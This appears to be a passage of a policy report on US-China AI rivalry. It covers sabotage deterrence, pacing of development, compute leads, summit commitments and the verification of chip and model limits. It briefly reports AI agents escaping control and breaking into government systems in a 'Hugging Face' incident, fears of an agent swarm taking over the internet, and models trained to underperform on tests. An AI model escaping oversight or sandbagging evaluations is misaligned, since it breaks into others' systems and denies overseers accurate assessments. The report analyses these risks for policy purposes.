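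Deterrence through the threat of sabotage is attractive because it does not require rival states to trust each other. It also gives a state that expects sabotage a reason to invite inspectors, since showing that a project is harmless is better than losing a data centre.

The main difficulty with sabotage is detection. Nuclear deterrence works by punishing an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the event, when the evidence is a training run that looks much like any other. Jason Ross Arnold calls this an "observability problem" in a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, an online magazine. A spy can count buildings, but a better algorithm may leave no outward sign, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised most American observers. A government would also have to decide when ordinary automation had become a bid for dominance, and there is no obvious red line because companies have used AI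 to help build AI for years.

A state that attacks AI projects on suspicion could often misjudge its targets. Suppose 5 of 100 large projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of those but wrongly suspects 10% of the others. It will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so if the state attacks every flagged project, about two thirds of its attacks will hit the wrong target. The victim can also misjudge, because training runs often fail by themselves and an engineer may not be able to tell a fault from sabotage. Attacks made with Chinese models are especially hard to trace, as Lee points out, so a criminal's attack on a data centre could look like Beijing's.

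Escalation after an attack on an AI data centre is hard to contain because the same site may also serve hospitals and banks, and the Pentagon runs commercial AI on its classified networks. American officers might see an attack meant to delay a training run as the opening of a war. Such an attack would not achieve much, since the victim would still have its researchers and methods, could move the work elsewhere and would probably guard it better.

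Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the better security that nearly everyone in Washington wants at AI companies. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to state hackers, China can both steal their models and threaten their projects. Better security would prevent the theft but also remove much of the threat, leaving mainly attacks on power lines and buildings, which are the most dangerous forms of sabotage. Mutual sabotage may therefore describe how two frightened governments would act, but it is a poor way to keep them calm.

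### Can the United States slow down alone?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower development for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Pacing, as he uses the word, means continuing development but leaving enough time between advances to align the models (make them reliably do what people intend) and let outsiders check the result.

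Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Second, democratic governments and their companies agree on common standards and on limits to the pace. Third, they seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", as Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Others share his general aim. According to the Center for American Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which does not define how pacing would work.

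Rhodium Group explains why pacing and export controls go together. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too, and export controls are a way to slow China without its consent. Critics of pacing start from the same premise but argue against slowing down, as in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

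Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if the United States used its entire lead to work on safety, it would usually gain less than a year. The remaining time would have to come from slowing China or from an agreement.

Parrack thinks this is the wrong lead to measure. He puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, higher than Rhodium's estimate, and estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers cannot use extra chips with full efficiency, he estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the American company could match its rival's pace with under a third of its chips (1 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 29%) and use the rest for safety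 work or customers.

He makes a similar argument about deployment. If China has 1 unit of compute to the United States' 9 and uses half of it for research, the United States can match that research and have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. Under Rhodium's less favourable estimate of a sixfold gap, the United States would still have 11 times as much left as China.

The argument is more vulnerable to another possibility Parrack considers, that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies split the nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work, so Rhodium's condition still applies. But it does show that a country with far more chips can slow its research somewhat without falling behind, as long as it keeps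 those chips.

### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

Anthropic has tried some of this on its own. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

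The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. The effect is small mainly because research continues in the meantime, so the delayed run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

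A delay of two or three days does little to slow AI down. But Anthropic's stated reasons were security and alignment, and six weeks' work on either could matter much more than the delay. The public cannot yet judge whether it does.

Waiting periods do better in the same model. They bar a company from using a new AI model to improve its next ones for a fixed time, and the delays add up because the wait applies to each new AI model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that this wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The median delays would then be about two months for research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work, but the ranges are very wide.

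If these estimates are right, the United States could impose the longer wait on its own companies and probably stay ahead of China. So the claim that the United States can slow down only if China does is too strong for a delay of a few months.

The claim is right for a delay of years, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes that good choices can make the risks very small. They disagree more about how long it takes to make AI safe, which nobody knows, than about China.

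### Do tighter controls make agreement harder?

In the racing model, a larger American lead lets the United States maintain a higher level of safety, which favours export controls. But controls may also increase enmity. If they double the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety the leader can maintain stays at 0.2. In the model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity.

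Limiting the competition by agreement is likely to be difficult. An agreement to hold AI at its present level would fix China in second place, and Chinese officials who see export controls as containment will suspect that this is its purpose. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each government as seeing the other as the problem before the September summit. Export controls also push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, and because Huawei keeps the number of those chips secret, a later agreement would be harder to check.

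Supporters of chip export controls answer that China will not agree to slow down if it expects to catch up, so the United States needs leverage first. This is reasonable, but leverage works in a negotiation only if the side that holds it might give something up. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls as they are. Beijing would then get a safer world but not the chips. That may be enough if its leaders come to fear AI as much as he does, but otherwise they would have little reason to agree.

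The events of November offer evidence for both sides of the debate over whether the competition can be limited. Washington announced its limits on remote access to chips days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting still produced promises on AI, so new controls need not stop the two governments from talking. But the promises required neither government to give anything up. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

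### What have the governments agreed?

| Meeting | Commitment on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | how either side would show it |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | what counts as an incident |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | "minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | what the minimum is, and which decisions are major |

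The Lima statement is the narrowest and the clearest. It covers one decision, which neither government had any wish to hand to a machine.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they set up a trade council. On the day of the second, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That summit still produced the dialogue and the incident channel, and the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

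The governments did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's version still calls it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a firmer limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

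Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

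The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting is the promise on military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is much narrower and would not rule out drones that pick their own targets in a small operation. Xi's comments were more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

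The promise to keep a human involved is also weak. Officers drew up the coordinates for the strike on the school in Minab, so keeping the promise would not have prevented that strike.

The incident channel is probably the most useful of these measures. If agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick message could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Such an escape is plausible, since in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government systems. But a government can't report an incident that a company hasn't disclosed to it, and Australia's government learned of one of those breaches only months later.

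Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What could inspectors check?

An agreement to slow AI down would need a way to catch cheating, because even a little cheating gives an advantage in a close race. Chips are the best thing to check because they are physical objects, few factories can make the advanced ones, and frontier training needs tens of thousands of them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts, so satellites and electricity records would reveal it.

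Small clusters are easy to hide among ordinary data centres. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 need only about 2.6 megawatts. Any limit on the number of chips also weakens as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 30,000 chips would after one year allow training that had previously needed 90,000.

Counting the chips tells an inspector nothing about what they compute. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It works in three stages:

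- Each chip occasionally stores a record of the weights it is working on.
- The developer keeps a log of the training run. Inspectors repeat small parts of it and check that they get the stored weights, so the developer cannot describe a forbidden run as a permitted one.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect enough unrecorded ones for a large run.

Today's chips were not built for this, and both governments would have to trust the device that keeps the records. That will be hard, since Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in the H20. The first inventory would also be a problem. If SemiAnalysis is right that China has restricted chips equivalent to about a million H100s, Beijing would have to either declare smuggled chips or submit a false inventory.

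Testing finished models is easier. American and British institutes already test Chinese models, and China can test any American model that its people can access. But this works only for models that a company has released or chooses to hand over, and Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much stronger unreleased models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could see unreleased models, and he regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would work well between American companies. Between the US and China, both governments would have to trust the evaluators, because neither will give the other's inspectors the same access as an employee to its best AI laboratory.

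No inspector described so far could detect, for example, a training method sent by email or a stolen model running on a few servers. Nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer thought about a strike before approving it. The promise from Shenzhen depends on officers doing so, so neither government could check whether the other was keeping it. A cap on very large training runs would be much easier to verify, but the two governments have not announced any talks about one.
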